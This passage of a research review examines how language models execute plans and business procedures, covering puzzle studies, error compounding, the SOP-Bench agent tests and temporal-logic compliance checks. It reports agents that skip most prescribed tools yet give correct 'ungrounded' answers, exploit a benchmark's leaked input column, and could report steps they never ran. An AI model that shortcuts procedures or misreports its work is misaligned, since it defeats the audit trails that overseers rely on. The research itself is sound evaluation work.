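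Several of these explanations can be true together. If a model has already learned the algorithm, that explains why the two conditions look alike but not why the runs fail. Stopping early or accumulating errors would explain the failures. For the Tower of Hanoi, I think the lack of any gain from supplying the method is decent evidence that the models weren't failing because they lacked it. It isn't evidence that they can't plan, and it doesn't show whether they executed the method poorly or stopped early.

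### Giving up and going wrong

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often models stop early. They gave six models 270 Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, and had a panel of language models check the answers for statements that the task was too long or beyond the model's capacity. They split the failures into those where the model gave up for one of these reasons and those where it tried but got the solution wrong.

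| Model | Gave up | Tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 33.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 58.4% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 94.9% |

The two models that gave up most often are the two whose reasoning the Apple study examined most closely, which supports Lawsen's argument. But the Apple researchers analysed only answers in the requested format, so their sample may have contained fewer outright refusals than this one.

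A model that gives up might have failed anyway. Igbinedion and colleagues trained a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, on correct solutions whose reasoning contained no such complaints. On puzzles with seven disks, the rate of complaints fell from 63% to 34%, but the success rate rose only from 3.3% to 6.7% (from one puzzle in 30 to two). This suggests that the model would have failed most of the runs it used to abandon even if it had continued.

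### A task that leaves only execution

Sinha and colleagues avoid the question of what a model already knows by supplying both the plan and the knowledge that the task requires. The knowledge is a dictionary in the prompt that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is the sequence of words the model receives, one or more per turn. In each turn, the model has to reply with the running total of all the values so far.

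Suppose the dictionary gives "alarm" the value 88, "coach" −31, "doubt" −64 and "cable" −32. The first turn contains "alarm" and "coach", so the correct reply is 57. The second contains "doubt" and "cable", so the model has to look up −64 and −32, add them to 57 and reply −39. An unguided condition would make no sense, because there is no task without the words. The researchers therefore measure execution directly instead of inferring it from a gain over unguided performance.

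The first experiment tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with one word per turn and no reasoning before the answer. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the smaller ones were also given all the information they needed.

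The models were almost perfect at each operation on its own, whether looking up a value or adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined when they had to keep a running total, and declined faster when they also had to look up the values.

### The effect of earlier errors

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, possibly because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

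Even with an entirely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length has some effect of its own. The largest models, with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell for the large models too as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute this to language models learning to continue a text in the most likely way, which after a series of mistakes means making another.

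Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, which reason before each answer, did not show this effect. They were about as accurate at turn 100 with a completely wrong history as with a correct one. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers over likely continuations, or because the set-up deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works on each turn afresh. Prompting the Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and telling models to recheck their earlier totals had mixed results.

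Showing the model only the most recent turns did help with the running total, because the last correct total contains everything the model needs. The same fix would be a bad one at the refund desk if it removed the record of the identity check.

Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six values at once, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100. The largest number of values that each model could add with at least 80% accuracy was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

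Real agents also repeat their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of those from GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% from WebShop (online shopping) and 48% from ALFWorld (household chores in a text game). These estimates are much less certain than the experimental results. If an agent makes the same mistake five times, the first may have caused the others, or the agent may have misunderstood the task from the start.

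### How small errors add up

If every step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ steps in a row all succeed with probability $p^n$. To find the length at which success falls to one half, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{\ln(p)}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to one half |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
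| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When $p$ is close to 1, this is roughly $0.693/(1-p)$, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can complete about ten times as many steps. On a test of single steps, the improvement from 99% to 99.9% would be less than one percentage point. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

By the same formula, success on the Tower of Hanoi can collapse as disks are added, even if the model's ability stays the same. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. At a constant 99.5% accuracy per move, a model would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight, 8% with nine and fewer than 1% with ten. If the model's accuracy per move is the same with and without the algorithm, its success rate at each number of disks will also be the same.

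In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) treat an abrupt drop as a sign that a model relies on heuristics, because real algorithmic reasoning should get worse gradually. The calculation above is a problem for this argument because a model that follows the correct algorithm but slips once in 200 moves would also show an abrupt drop, as the paper's own formula for the puzzle implies.

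### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues present it as an illustration, and their data depart from it. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its task accuracy fell to one half by turn 15. A constant per-turn accuracy would have to be only about 95.5% to produce that fall, so the model's later turns were worse than its first. Self-conditioning also meant that one error made others more likely.

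The Tower of Hanoi results don't fit a constant accuracy per move either. If half of the runs with eight disks have gone wrong by move 50, the accuracy per move is about 98.6%. At that rate, a model would solve only about 65% of puzzles with five disks, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them. It also sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and failed before move 50 with twelve. A single accuracy per move measured on small puzzles would therefore overestimate performance on large ones.

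Errors can also cluster on particular steps. Pushkin and Abbé had models produce each move of Checker Jumping in a separate call, starting from the correct position, and found that most moves almost never went wrong. But on a few moves, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 failed more than half the time once the board was large enough. Different models mostly had difficulty with different moves. A run is likely to fail when it reaches one of these moves, so the average accuracy per step is a poor guide to the chance of finishing.

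### Newer models and one move per call

Newer models still fail on large puzzles when they have to write out the whole solution themselves. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, among them the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. They report that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than 50%.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at block-stacking problems and writes more reasoning in proportion to the complexity of the plan. The models in the Apple study, by contrast, wrote less reasoning as problems approached the difficulty at which their accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of space left.

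*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) sizes each puzzle to fit the model's output limit. It allows 12 tokens per move and stops at eight disks for a model that can write 32,000 tokens. The output limit therefore can't explain failures, but other difficulties remain. Across the benchmark's 44 kinds of task, GPT-5's accuracy was 16.81% lower without tools. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so their collapse points are probably too low for current systems.

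A different harness can raise the limit much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their harness makes a separate call for each move and gives the model only what it needs for that move. It repeats the call until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other, and discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format. If the correct answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

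$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If each call is 99% accurate, requiring a three-vote lead leaves about one error in a million moves, so the whole run has roughly a one-in-three chance of success. Requiring a four-vote lead raises that chance to about 99%. Relatively small models without reasoning were good enough. A model's failure at eight disks in a single answer therefore does not show how many steps it can carry out when a harness isolates each step and checks it by voting.

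Voting depends on errors being at least partly independent, and on the difficult moves in Checker Jumping they were not. With one call per move and a required lead of three votes, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers of each colour but 16% with 12. The most common answer on those moves was wrong, so more votes made it more likely to win. Typically, the model left out one checker when copying a long row of identical ones.

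Pushkin and Abbé's remedy has the model predict several moves ahead whenever its answers for one move disagree, and combines predictions that start from neighbouring positions. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. In the Apple study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at about 24 moves. The model, the harness and the supplied strategy all changed between the two studies, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

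Their analysis of o4-mini's errors also shows that "execution" can refer to two steps, choosing a move and carrying it out. In Checker Jumping, the model usually chose the right move and then wrote down the wrong board. In the Tower of Hanoi, most errors were wrong choices of move, even though the prompt contained the optimal strategy. A model given a general method still has to apply it to the current position, and it can choose the wrong move but carry that move out correctly. Repeating the Checker Jumping test with and without Pushkin and Abbé's strategy would improve on Apple's experiment, because that strategy at least tells the model how to choose each move.

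## Business procedures given whole or one step at a time

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, the model received the plan one turn at a time, so it never had to find its place in a longer document. An agent following a business procedure usually gets the whole procedure at once, so before each action it has to work out which step it has reached and which tool that step needs. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters gave agents the same procedure either whole or step by step and compared the results across 15,475 runs.

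Both conditions give the agent the procedure. Comparing them can distinguish between reconstructing a procedure from a document and executing its steps, but it can't show whether an agent could have planned the work without one. *SupChain-Bench* tests agents with and without a procedure, and GPT-5 scored 84.7% with it and 35.7% without it. However, the grader checks whether the agent retrieved the same information as a script that follows the procedure, so an agent without the procedure has to guess which information it needs to retrieve.

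### How SOP-Bench builds and scores its tasks

Schabert and Peters took their tasks from SOP-Bench, the source of the health centre's double insurance check. According to Nandi and colleagues, experts in each field drafted the procedures for the current version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet revised them for consistency and generated the test data and tools, and the experts checked the results. For the first version, from 2025, Nandi and colleagues wrote that the model generated the procedures under human oversight. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the wording is the experts' own.

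The procedure for registering patients shows how detailed the procedures are. It assigns points for smoking (0 for never, 1 for formerly, 2 for currently), for alcohol (0 to 3) and for exercise (−1 to 2, with more points for less exercise). A former smoker who drinks heavily and never exercises gets 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 points. The agent must later confirm that the patient's lifestyle risk is "within parameters", but the procedure never defines that phrase.

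The tools are mock-ups. For every task, a table stores the output of each tool call in advance, and the tool is supposed to look it up. This makes runs repeatable but leaves out the timeouts and changed data formats that an agent would meet in a real company.

SOP-Bench reports how many tasks the agent marked as complete, how many of those it got right, and how many of all the tasks it got right. The best combination of model and harness got 100% of the patient registrations right but only 58% of the tasks in "know your business", the vetting of new business customers. The framework records every tool call, but none of the three figures uses that record, so an agent that skips most of the procedure and gives the right answer gets full credit. Nandi and colleagues nevertheless write in the benchmark's announcement that an agent "earns its score by completing the procedure".

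### The two conditions

Before the main experiment, Schabert and Peters rewrote the procedures using the keywords that mark requirements in internet standards, such as MUST, SHOULD and MAY. The keywords alone made almost no difference. The version that worked also named the exact tool and parameters for each step, stated the thresholds for decisions and covered unusual cases.

In a preliminary test on twelve domains, DeepSeek V3.2 got 60.8% of tasks right with the original procedures and 82.6% with the rewritten ones. When it received the rewritten procedures one step at a time, it got 78.0%. The content of the procedures therefore mattered much more than how the agent received them. Some of the new content was facts, such as the refund desk's $100 limit. Adding only a list of tool information to the original text raised the score by less than a percentage point.

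Both conditions of the main experiment used the rewritten procedures. In the first, the agent's instructions contained the whole procedure. In the second, the agent called a tool to get the first step, and it received each later step only after carrying out the current one and reporting the result in a fixed format. At the refund desk, this second agent would verify the customer's identity before reading about a $100 limit. The server that releases the steps relies on the agent's report and does not check that each step was completed.

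The researchers tested four open-weight models: the small Ministral 3 8B and the much larger DeepSeek V3.2, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5. They ran each model once per condition on every task in 13 domains. The results below cover 12 of those domains, or about 1,880 runs per model in each condition. The researchers left out video annotation because its procedure branches too widely for their measure of compliance.

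### Correct answers without most of the tools

That measure is tool coverage. Let $C$ be the set of tools the agent called in a run, and $N$ the set of tools that the task should need:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A run counts as compliant if its coverage is at least 0.5. Suppose a task needs six tools. An agent that calls three of them, one twice, and also calls an irrelevant tool has a coverage of 3/6, which is just enough to be compliant. An agent that calls only two of the six has a coverage of 2/6, so if its answer is correct, it counts as ungrounded. Grounded success is the share of all runs that are both correct and compliant. Adding the share with ungrounded answers gives the ordinary success rate.

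When the agents had the whole procedure, they gave ungrounded answers in between 2.1% (GLM 5) and 4.5% (Ministral) of runs. About half of these answers came from know-your-business tasks, which make up fewer than 5% of all tasks.

| Know your business (90 tasks) | Correct, whole procedure | Of these, ungrounded | Correct, stepwise | Of these, ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 50 | 22 (44%) | 39 | 3 (8%) |
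| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73 | 36 (49%) | 35 | 0 |
| GLM 5 | 65 | 20 (31%) | 50 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71 | 34 (48%) | 54 | 0 |

For a bank that has to be able to prove it vetted a customer, the number of grounded answers matters more than the number of correct ones. When DeepSeek V3.2 received the procedure one step at a time, its correct answers fell from 73 to 35, but its grounded answers barely changed, from 37 to 35. Kimi K2.5 also gave fewer correct answers, but its grounded answers rose from 37 to 54.

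The paper's introduction describes the ungrounded answers as ones the agent gave without running any of the prescribed tools, but the measure shows only that the agent ran fewer than half of them.

How the agents got these answers right is less clear. Schabert and Peters suggest that the rewritten rules are explicit enough for a model to infer the outcome from the task data. This fits their preliminary test, in which the ungrounded share of DeepSeek V3.2's correct answers rose from 0.3% with the original procedures to 5.1% with the rewritten ones. Some answers may also be lucky guesses where a procedure has only a few possible verdicts. Agents that skipped the tools were still right much less often. Based on the published rates, Ministral was right in about 19% of its non-compliant runs and Kimi K2.5 in about 42%, compared with 80% and 90% of their compliant ones.

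Across the twelve domains, giving agents the procedure one step at a time cut ungrounded answers to 0.2% or 0.3% of runs for every model. Part of this drop comes from the design, because an agent has to ask for each step to reach the end. An agent could still report steps it never carried out, but the low rates suggest that agents seldom skipped most of a procedure this way.

### Why accuracy fell among the small model's compliant runs

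Grounded success is the compliance rate multiplied by the accuracy of the compliant runs. For Ministral given the whole procedure, that is 75.9% × 80.4% = 61.0%. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result with the whole procedure first, then with stepwise delivery.

| Model | Compliance rate | Accuracy of compliant runs | Grounded success | Change in ordinary success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
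| Ministral 3 8B | 75.9% → 94.7% | 80.4% → 71.2% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.5% → 97.2% | 90.8% → 81.3% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92.0% → 98.9% | 92.2% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.5% → 98.7% | 90.4% → 84.9% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 |

According to the main text, the accuracy of Ministral's compliant runs stayed roughly the same, but the appendix shows a nine-point drop. The drop could mean that Ministral executed the steps worse when it received them one at a time, or only that the group of compliant runs had changed.

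Out of every 1,000 tasks, Ministral complies on 759 when given the whole procedure and gets 610 of those right. When given one step at a time, it complies on 947 and gets 675 right. If it still gets 610 right on the original 759, then it gets only 65 of the 188 new ones right, or about 35%. These would be mostly hard tasks on which it gave up on the procedure or took a shortcut when given the whole procedure. Adding them lowers the compliant group's accuracy to 71%, even though the model has not become worse at any task.

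This explanation, which Schabert and Peters give for all four models, can't be complete. If the only change were that more runs became compliant, grounded success could never fall. GLM 5's fell by 2.9 points, more than chance would easily explain, so it must have failed some tasks it had previously completed in a compliant run. This result is somewhat fragile, since averaging over domains instead of runs gives a gain of 0.8 points instead of a loss. Ministral could have had similar losses that its figures don't show. Each model attempted the same tasks in both conditions, so the researchers could check this by comparing accuracy on the tasks where a model complied both times.

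Ministral's gain is also smaller than the rise in grounded success suggests. Its ordinary success rate rose by only 2.3 points (95% interval −0.7 to 5.4), and the other 4.2 points of the grounded gain correspond to the drop in ungrounded answers. Giving the procedure one step at a time clearly changed how the model reached its answers, but it may not have produced more correct ones.

Schabert and Peters conclude that Ministral could execute the individual steps but had trouble reconstructing the procedure from a long document. The jump in compliance is good evidence that it had trouble with reconstruction. The claim that it could execute the steps needs qualifying, because the model still got nearly three in ten compliant runs wrong when the server gave it the exact next step.

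### Branching procedures

All three larger models got fewer answers right when given the procedure one step at a time. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the loss of shortcuts, which accounts for all of DeepSeek V3.2's decline but less than half of GLM 5's. GLM 5 also gave fewer grounded answers.

The effect of stepwise delivery varied widely between domains. It raised grounded success by an average of 39.8 points in detecting spoofed web traffic, where agents given the whole procedure had complied poorly. Ministral went from 6% to 64% in that domain, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 9% to 68%. The average gain of 13.3 points in patient registration came almost entirely from GLM 5, which went from 48% to 100%, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 did slightly worse. The largest losses were in classifying videos (21.6 points) and in the harder of two procedures for detecting referral-scheme abuse (14.0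 points). Both procedures branch heavily.

The easier of the two referral procedures has three tools and three possible outcomes, and the harder one has six tools and seven possible outcomes. Giving agents the procedure one step at a time lowered scores by an average of 6.4 points on the easier version and by more than twice that on the harder one. Strong models given the whole procedure scored about the same on both versions. In the tests by Nandi and colleagues, Claude 4 Opus scored 95% on the easier version and 98% on the harder with one harness, and 97% and 96% with the other. The extra branches seem to cause trouble mainly when the agent can't see them in advance. However, some of the domain results are based on only a few dozen tasks, and the study gives no margins of error for them.

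The refund procedure shows how this could happen. Suppose the server released the $100 rule as one step and the exception for damaged goods as the next. A customer asks for a $150 refund for a lamp that arrived broken. Because the amount is over $100, the agent passes the request to a supervisor, and only then reads that it should have paid. An agent with the whole procedure could have read both the rule and the exception before acting.

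Something similar happened in a pilot run of the customer-service procedure. The conditions for escalating a case came before those for treating it as resolved, so agents escalated cases that they should have closed. A program that revises procedures found the fault in the step-by-step records and reversed the order within a minute. The disadvantage of stepwise delivery then shrank from 14 points to 4. The records would also be useful to a firm with no other interest in stepwise delivery, since a wrong final answer doesn't show which line of the procedure led to it.

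Models can follow a procedure poorly even when they see all of it. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks based on procedures at the Chinese company Meituan, with the full text in the prompt and no tools. The best model scored 46 out of 100, on a scale that gave 20 points to a wrong answer in the right format. In procedures with long chains of conditions, models often skipped intermediate steps because they wrongly judged that the conditions for a later step had been met. When an instruction said to put step 9 ahead of step 3 if both applied, they tended to follow step 3 anyway. The scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers chose inputs that had caused trouble for the company's own staff. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

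One remedy for the look-ahead problem is to have the harness choose the branch. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 703 simulated customer-service conversations. In one condition, the agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a control program read the result of each tool call, selected the next step, and gave the agent only that step and its tools. The scoring was much stricter than tool coverage. A conversation scored zero if any call was missing, extra or misplaced, and otherwise its score was the share of correct parameters.

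| GPT-4o | Whole procedure | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply a required detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| Average over the three domains | 0.564 | 0.717 |

Receiving the steps one at a time helped GPT-4o only in disrupted conversations. When nothing went wrong, it could evidently reconstruct these procedures from the prompt. In disrupted conversations, agents given the whole procedure often continued after a failed call or without a detail they needed. Agents given one step at a time could not use the tools for later steps, which must have prevented many of these errors whether or not the agent understood that it should stop. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, did improve in undisrupted conversations, from 0.234 to 0.504.

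This design leaves the agent even less planning to do than Schabert and Peters's design did. The control program, rather than the agent, makes the decision in step 3 of the refund procedure. A high score therefore reflects both the agent and the control program, and it depends on someone having turned every condition in the procedure into a rule that a program can evaluate.

### The warehouse tool that punished obedience

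SOP-Bench also has a procedure for inspecting packages in a warehouse. Schabert and Peters left it out of the main experiment because one of its tools was faulty. The tool is supposed to check whether a package's barcode matches the order, and the agent takes a different path depending on the result. But the tool ignored the stored result for the barcode and reported a match whenever the purchase order number was even and a mismatch whenever it was odd.

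Suppose a package with order number 4182 has the wrong barcode, but the tool reports a match. An agent that follows the procedure processes the package as if the barcode were right, and the grader marks its answer wrong. An agent that never calls the tool can find the true value in a column that happens to be in the task's input data.

The tool and the answer key disagreed in 62 of 150 cases, so an agent that followed the procedure perfectly could get at most 88 right, or 58.7%. In the preliminary test, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45% with stepwise delivery, although its records showed that it carried out the steps correctly every time. Other faults in the tools caused the 14-point gap between its score and the maximum. With the whole procedure it scored 57%, because it worked out the answer from the column.

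Stepwise delivery lowered the agent's score by 12 points because it made the agent more compliant, and the benchmark penalised compliance. An evaluator with only these two scores would wrongly conclude that stepwise delivery had made the agent worse. The same would happen when comparing runs with and without a procedure if the procedure required the agent to use a broken tool that it would otherwise have ignored.

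Neither agent is simply right or wrong. A sensible warehouse clerk who noticed that the scanner contradicted the paperwork would report it, but SOP-Bench gives no credit for that in either condition.

The fault may also have affected the benchmark's published results. Nandi and colleagues report a top warehouse score of 69%, for Claude 4.1 Opus, which is above the ceiling for an obedient agent. Their version has 200 warehouse tasks instead of 150, so its ceiling may differ. If it is similar, the top agent probably got some of its score by ignoring the tool.

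### What tool coverage misses

Tool coverage is based only on the names of the tools an agent calls. An agent that pays a refund before verifying the customer, or looks up the wrong order, gets the same coverage as one that calls the same tools correctly. Detecting such errors requires formal rules about the sequence and arguments of the calls.

The rise in compliance holds if the threshold is moved from one half to any value between 0.3 and 0.7. But if a run has to include every expected tool, GLM 5's compliance falls from 87% to 84% with stepwise delivery, and Kimi K2.5's from 89% to 83%. For these two models, stepwise delivery may have kept agents from skipping most of a procedure but made them more likely to leave out a tool or two.

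But the stricter criterion isn't clearly better, because SOP-Bench doesn't list the tools each task requires. A procedure may let the agent stop early when a check fails, and a run that rightly stops there will look incomplete. Schabert and Peters tried to infer the required tools from the correct runs. Stepwise delivery looked worse when they used whole-procedure runs as the reference, and whole-procedure delivery looked worse by a similar amount when they used stepwise runs. To settle the question, someone would have to go through the tasks and list the tools each one needs.

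The main results have a milder form of the same problem. For customer service and video classification, the researchers took the expected tools from correct runs in which the agent had the whole procedure, which disadvantages stepwise delivery. Without these two domains, Ministral's gain in grounded success grows from 6.5 to 8.8 points and DeepSeek V3.2's from 0.4 to 5.0, while GLM 5's loss disappears. Video classification had the largest loss of any domain, so removing it was bound to improve the results somewhat.

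The study examines the order of calls only by measuring how often compliant runs in a domain follow the most common sequence. With stepwise delivery, this share rose for every model, but only the increases for DeepSeek V3.2 (from 65% to 78%) and GLM 5 (from 70% to 77%) were statistically significant. On dangerous goods, GLM 5 went from six different sequences to one. Ministral used a greater number of different sequences, even though the server gave it the steps in a fixed order. A firm that chose stepwise delivery to make a small model predictable would get less predictability than it might expect.

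Stepwise delivery also changed several things at once. The agent read a shorter instruction at each step, couldn't see later steps, and received guidance that the other condition lacked, such as an instruction to treat an empty tool result as a success. The researchers had also corrected the procedures using records from stepwise pilot runs on the same tasks, which may have tailored the text to that condition. Stepwise runs cost between 2.1 and 2.9 times as much because the agent rereads the growing conversation at every step.

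To separate some of these effects, Schabert and Peters propose a third condition in which the agent receives one step at a time but may ask to see any other. If compliance stayed high, the shorter instructions would explain most of it. If the losses on branching procedures also disappeared, that would be good evidence that the agents had needed to look ahead.

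## Checking the action record against rules and against the agent's own plan

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses each requirement of a procedure as a formal rule about the order and content of tool calls. A program checks the trajectory against these rules, so it can catch ordering errors that tool coverage misses. Because no person or model judges the run, the same trajectory always gets the same score.

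### One rule and two refunds

The rules are in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. In this notation, "verify identity before any refund" becomes

$$\neg\,\text{refund}\;\;\mathsf{W}\;\;\text{verify}$$

The sign ¬ means "not", and W, or "weak until", means that the statement on its left holds until the one on its right comes true, or for the whole run if it never does. The agent must therefore not make a refund call before it has made a verification call. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives a similar example, a rule forbidding access to data whenever the agent is not authenticated.

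Suppose customer 17 asks for $80 back.

| Call | Agent that passes | Agent that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify customer 17 | Look up the order |
| 2 | Look up the order | Refund $80 |
| 3 | Refund $80 | Verify customer 17 |
| 4 | Send confirmation | Send confirmation |

Both agents use all four tools and leave the database in the same state, but the agent on the right breaks the rule at its second call.

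An agent that verifies customer 17 and then refunds customer 18 would still pass, because the rule doesn't specify the customer. AgentLTL also allows variables, so an evaluator can require that every refund come after a verification of the same customer.

The exact form of a rule can determine whether a correct run passes. AgentLTL's ready-made ordering check compares the first call to each of two tools and fails if either call is missing. This works when the evaluator knows all the right calls in advance. At the refund desk, it would wrongly fail an agent that verifies a customer and then passes a $150 request to a supervisor, because that run contains no refund call.

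A harness can enforce some rules during the run. If the agent proposes a refund before verification, the harness can block the call, because nothing the agent does later could repair the breach. But the harness can't enforce "every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation" this way, because the confirmation could still come at any time before the run ends.

### Seven models on arithmetic procedures

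Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on artificial procedures whose tools have names like "tool_a" and do fixed calculations on whole numbers. In one procedure, the agent fetches a list, sends the even numbers to one tool and the odd numbers to another, and adds up the results with a third. The prompt always contains the full procedure, so the agent doesn't need to know any private facts. Because no model is run without the procedure, the study measures compliance rather than how much the procedure improves performance.

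The procedures come from twelve templates with loops, branches or both. Each template has five difficulty levels, and the tasks need between 2 and 50 calls. Every model ran 360 times in each of three settings. In the first, the harness did not intervene. In the second, it blocked any call that broke an enforceable rule and sent a warning, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the third and strictest, it blocked such calls and ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

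The compliance score is a weighted share of the rules that the run satisfied:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all the rules}}$$

The rule for the full sequence of calls has a weight of 4, a rule about the order of two calls has a weight of 3, and a rule about the exact inputs of a call has a weight of 1. In one sample task the weights add up to 46.5, so a run that breaks only one rule about the order of two calls still scores 0.94. A run can score this high even if the rule it broke was the one on identity checks, which would worry a shop using the agent.

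| Model | Compliance, no intervention | Correct answers, no intervention | Compliance, with warnings | Correct answers, with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 98.9% | 0.896 | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 43.3% | 0.829 | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 82.8% | 0.891 | 76.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 50.8% | 0.961 | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 94.4% | 0.823 | 71.1% |
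| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 32.5% | 0.717 | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 55.6% | 0.867 | 78.6% |

Without intervention, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave correct answers in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the full sequence of calls. It mostly made the right calls in a different order, passing about 95% of the checks on the number of calls and 96% of those on their exact inputs.

Some of these violations must be harmless, because the rules come from one reference run per task. If the list is 8, 3, 2, the reference run calls the even-number tool, the odd-number tool and the even-number tool again. An agent that handles both even numbers first makes the same three calls and gets the same sum, but breaks the sequence rule. Elkoussy and Perez also report that models sent calls in one batch when the procedure had them one after another. This is harmless for independent sums, but an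 agent that sent the identity check and the refund together would issue the refund before knowing the result of the check. *MANTRA* (2026), a method for generating compliance tests, checks the order only of calls that depend on one another, which seems the better rule for most procedures.

Qwen3-Next-80B showed the opposite pattern, ranking second in compliance but getting fewer than half of its answers right. On one template, Gemma-4-26B scored 96.5% for compliance but got only 6.7% of the answers right. That template has no tool for the final addition, so the model has to add the numbers itself and may make mistakes there. Rules about tool calls can't detect a mistake that the agent makes between calls.

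Averages like those in the table also can't show how many runs were both correct and compliant. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) counts such runs, using eight models and up to 32 attempts per task. On the average task, 33.7% of attempts succeeded without a forbidden call. Models completed 35 of the 644 tasks only by breaking a rule. An evaluator should check these tasks by hand before blaming the agents, because a rule may have made success impossible, as the faulty warehouse tool did.

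### Longer procedures

The gap between compliance and correctness widened as the procedures grew longer. Compliance scores typically varied by less than five points across the five levels. Without intervention, Gemma-4-26B's correct answers fell from 38.9% at the easiest level to 25.0% at the hardest, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell from 62.5% to 56.9%. Qwen3.5-397B's stayed near 98.6%.

This is largely because small errors add up, as they did in the puzzles. An agent that gets 99% of its calls right satisfies about the same share of rules however long the procedure is, but it is less likely to finish a longer one without a mistake. As procedures get longer, more runs can therefore fail even if the compliance score stays steady.

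### Rules that are too strict

A consistent check can still be wrong. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where particular functions and classes are defined in 16 Python projects. An answer counted as grounded only if every name in it appeared in a file the agent had opened. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% of the questions correctly, but none of those answers counted as grounded.

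Across the three models, correct answers were more common for the least popular projects (52.0%) than for the most popular (24.0%). This counts against the suggested explanation that the models answered from memory, because they should remember popular projects better. Many agents may instead have seen the file's path in a directory listing, which doesn't count as evidence under the rule. A stricter prompt raised the share of grounded answers, mostly because the larger models more often refused to answer, and a refusal contains no names to check.

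### What a warning changes

A low compliance score could come from an agent that can't follow the procedure or from one that strays but would correct itself if alerted. The warning setting helps to distinguish these cases. With warnings, Gemma-4-31B passed 91% of the full-sequence checks, up from 29%, and its correct answers rose from 50.8% to 91.1%, so it could evidently carry out most of these procedures. Gemma-4-26B also complied better with warnings, but it got no more answers right.

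When the harness ended runs after repeated violations, Gemma-4-31B fell back to 50.0% correct and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 32.5%. The rules were the same, so both models had depended on being able to make several mistakes and recover. When a model improves with warnings but not with forced stops, Elkoussy and Perez interpret this as a sign that its mistakes are correctable rather than that it lacks an ability. That is reasonable, although a warning also gives the agent information about the procedure, so the agent doesn't recover entirely on its own.

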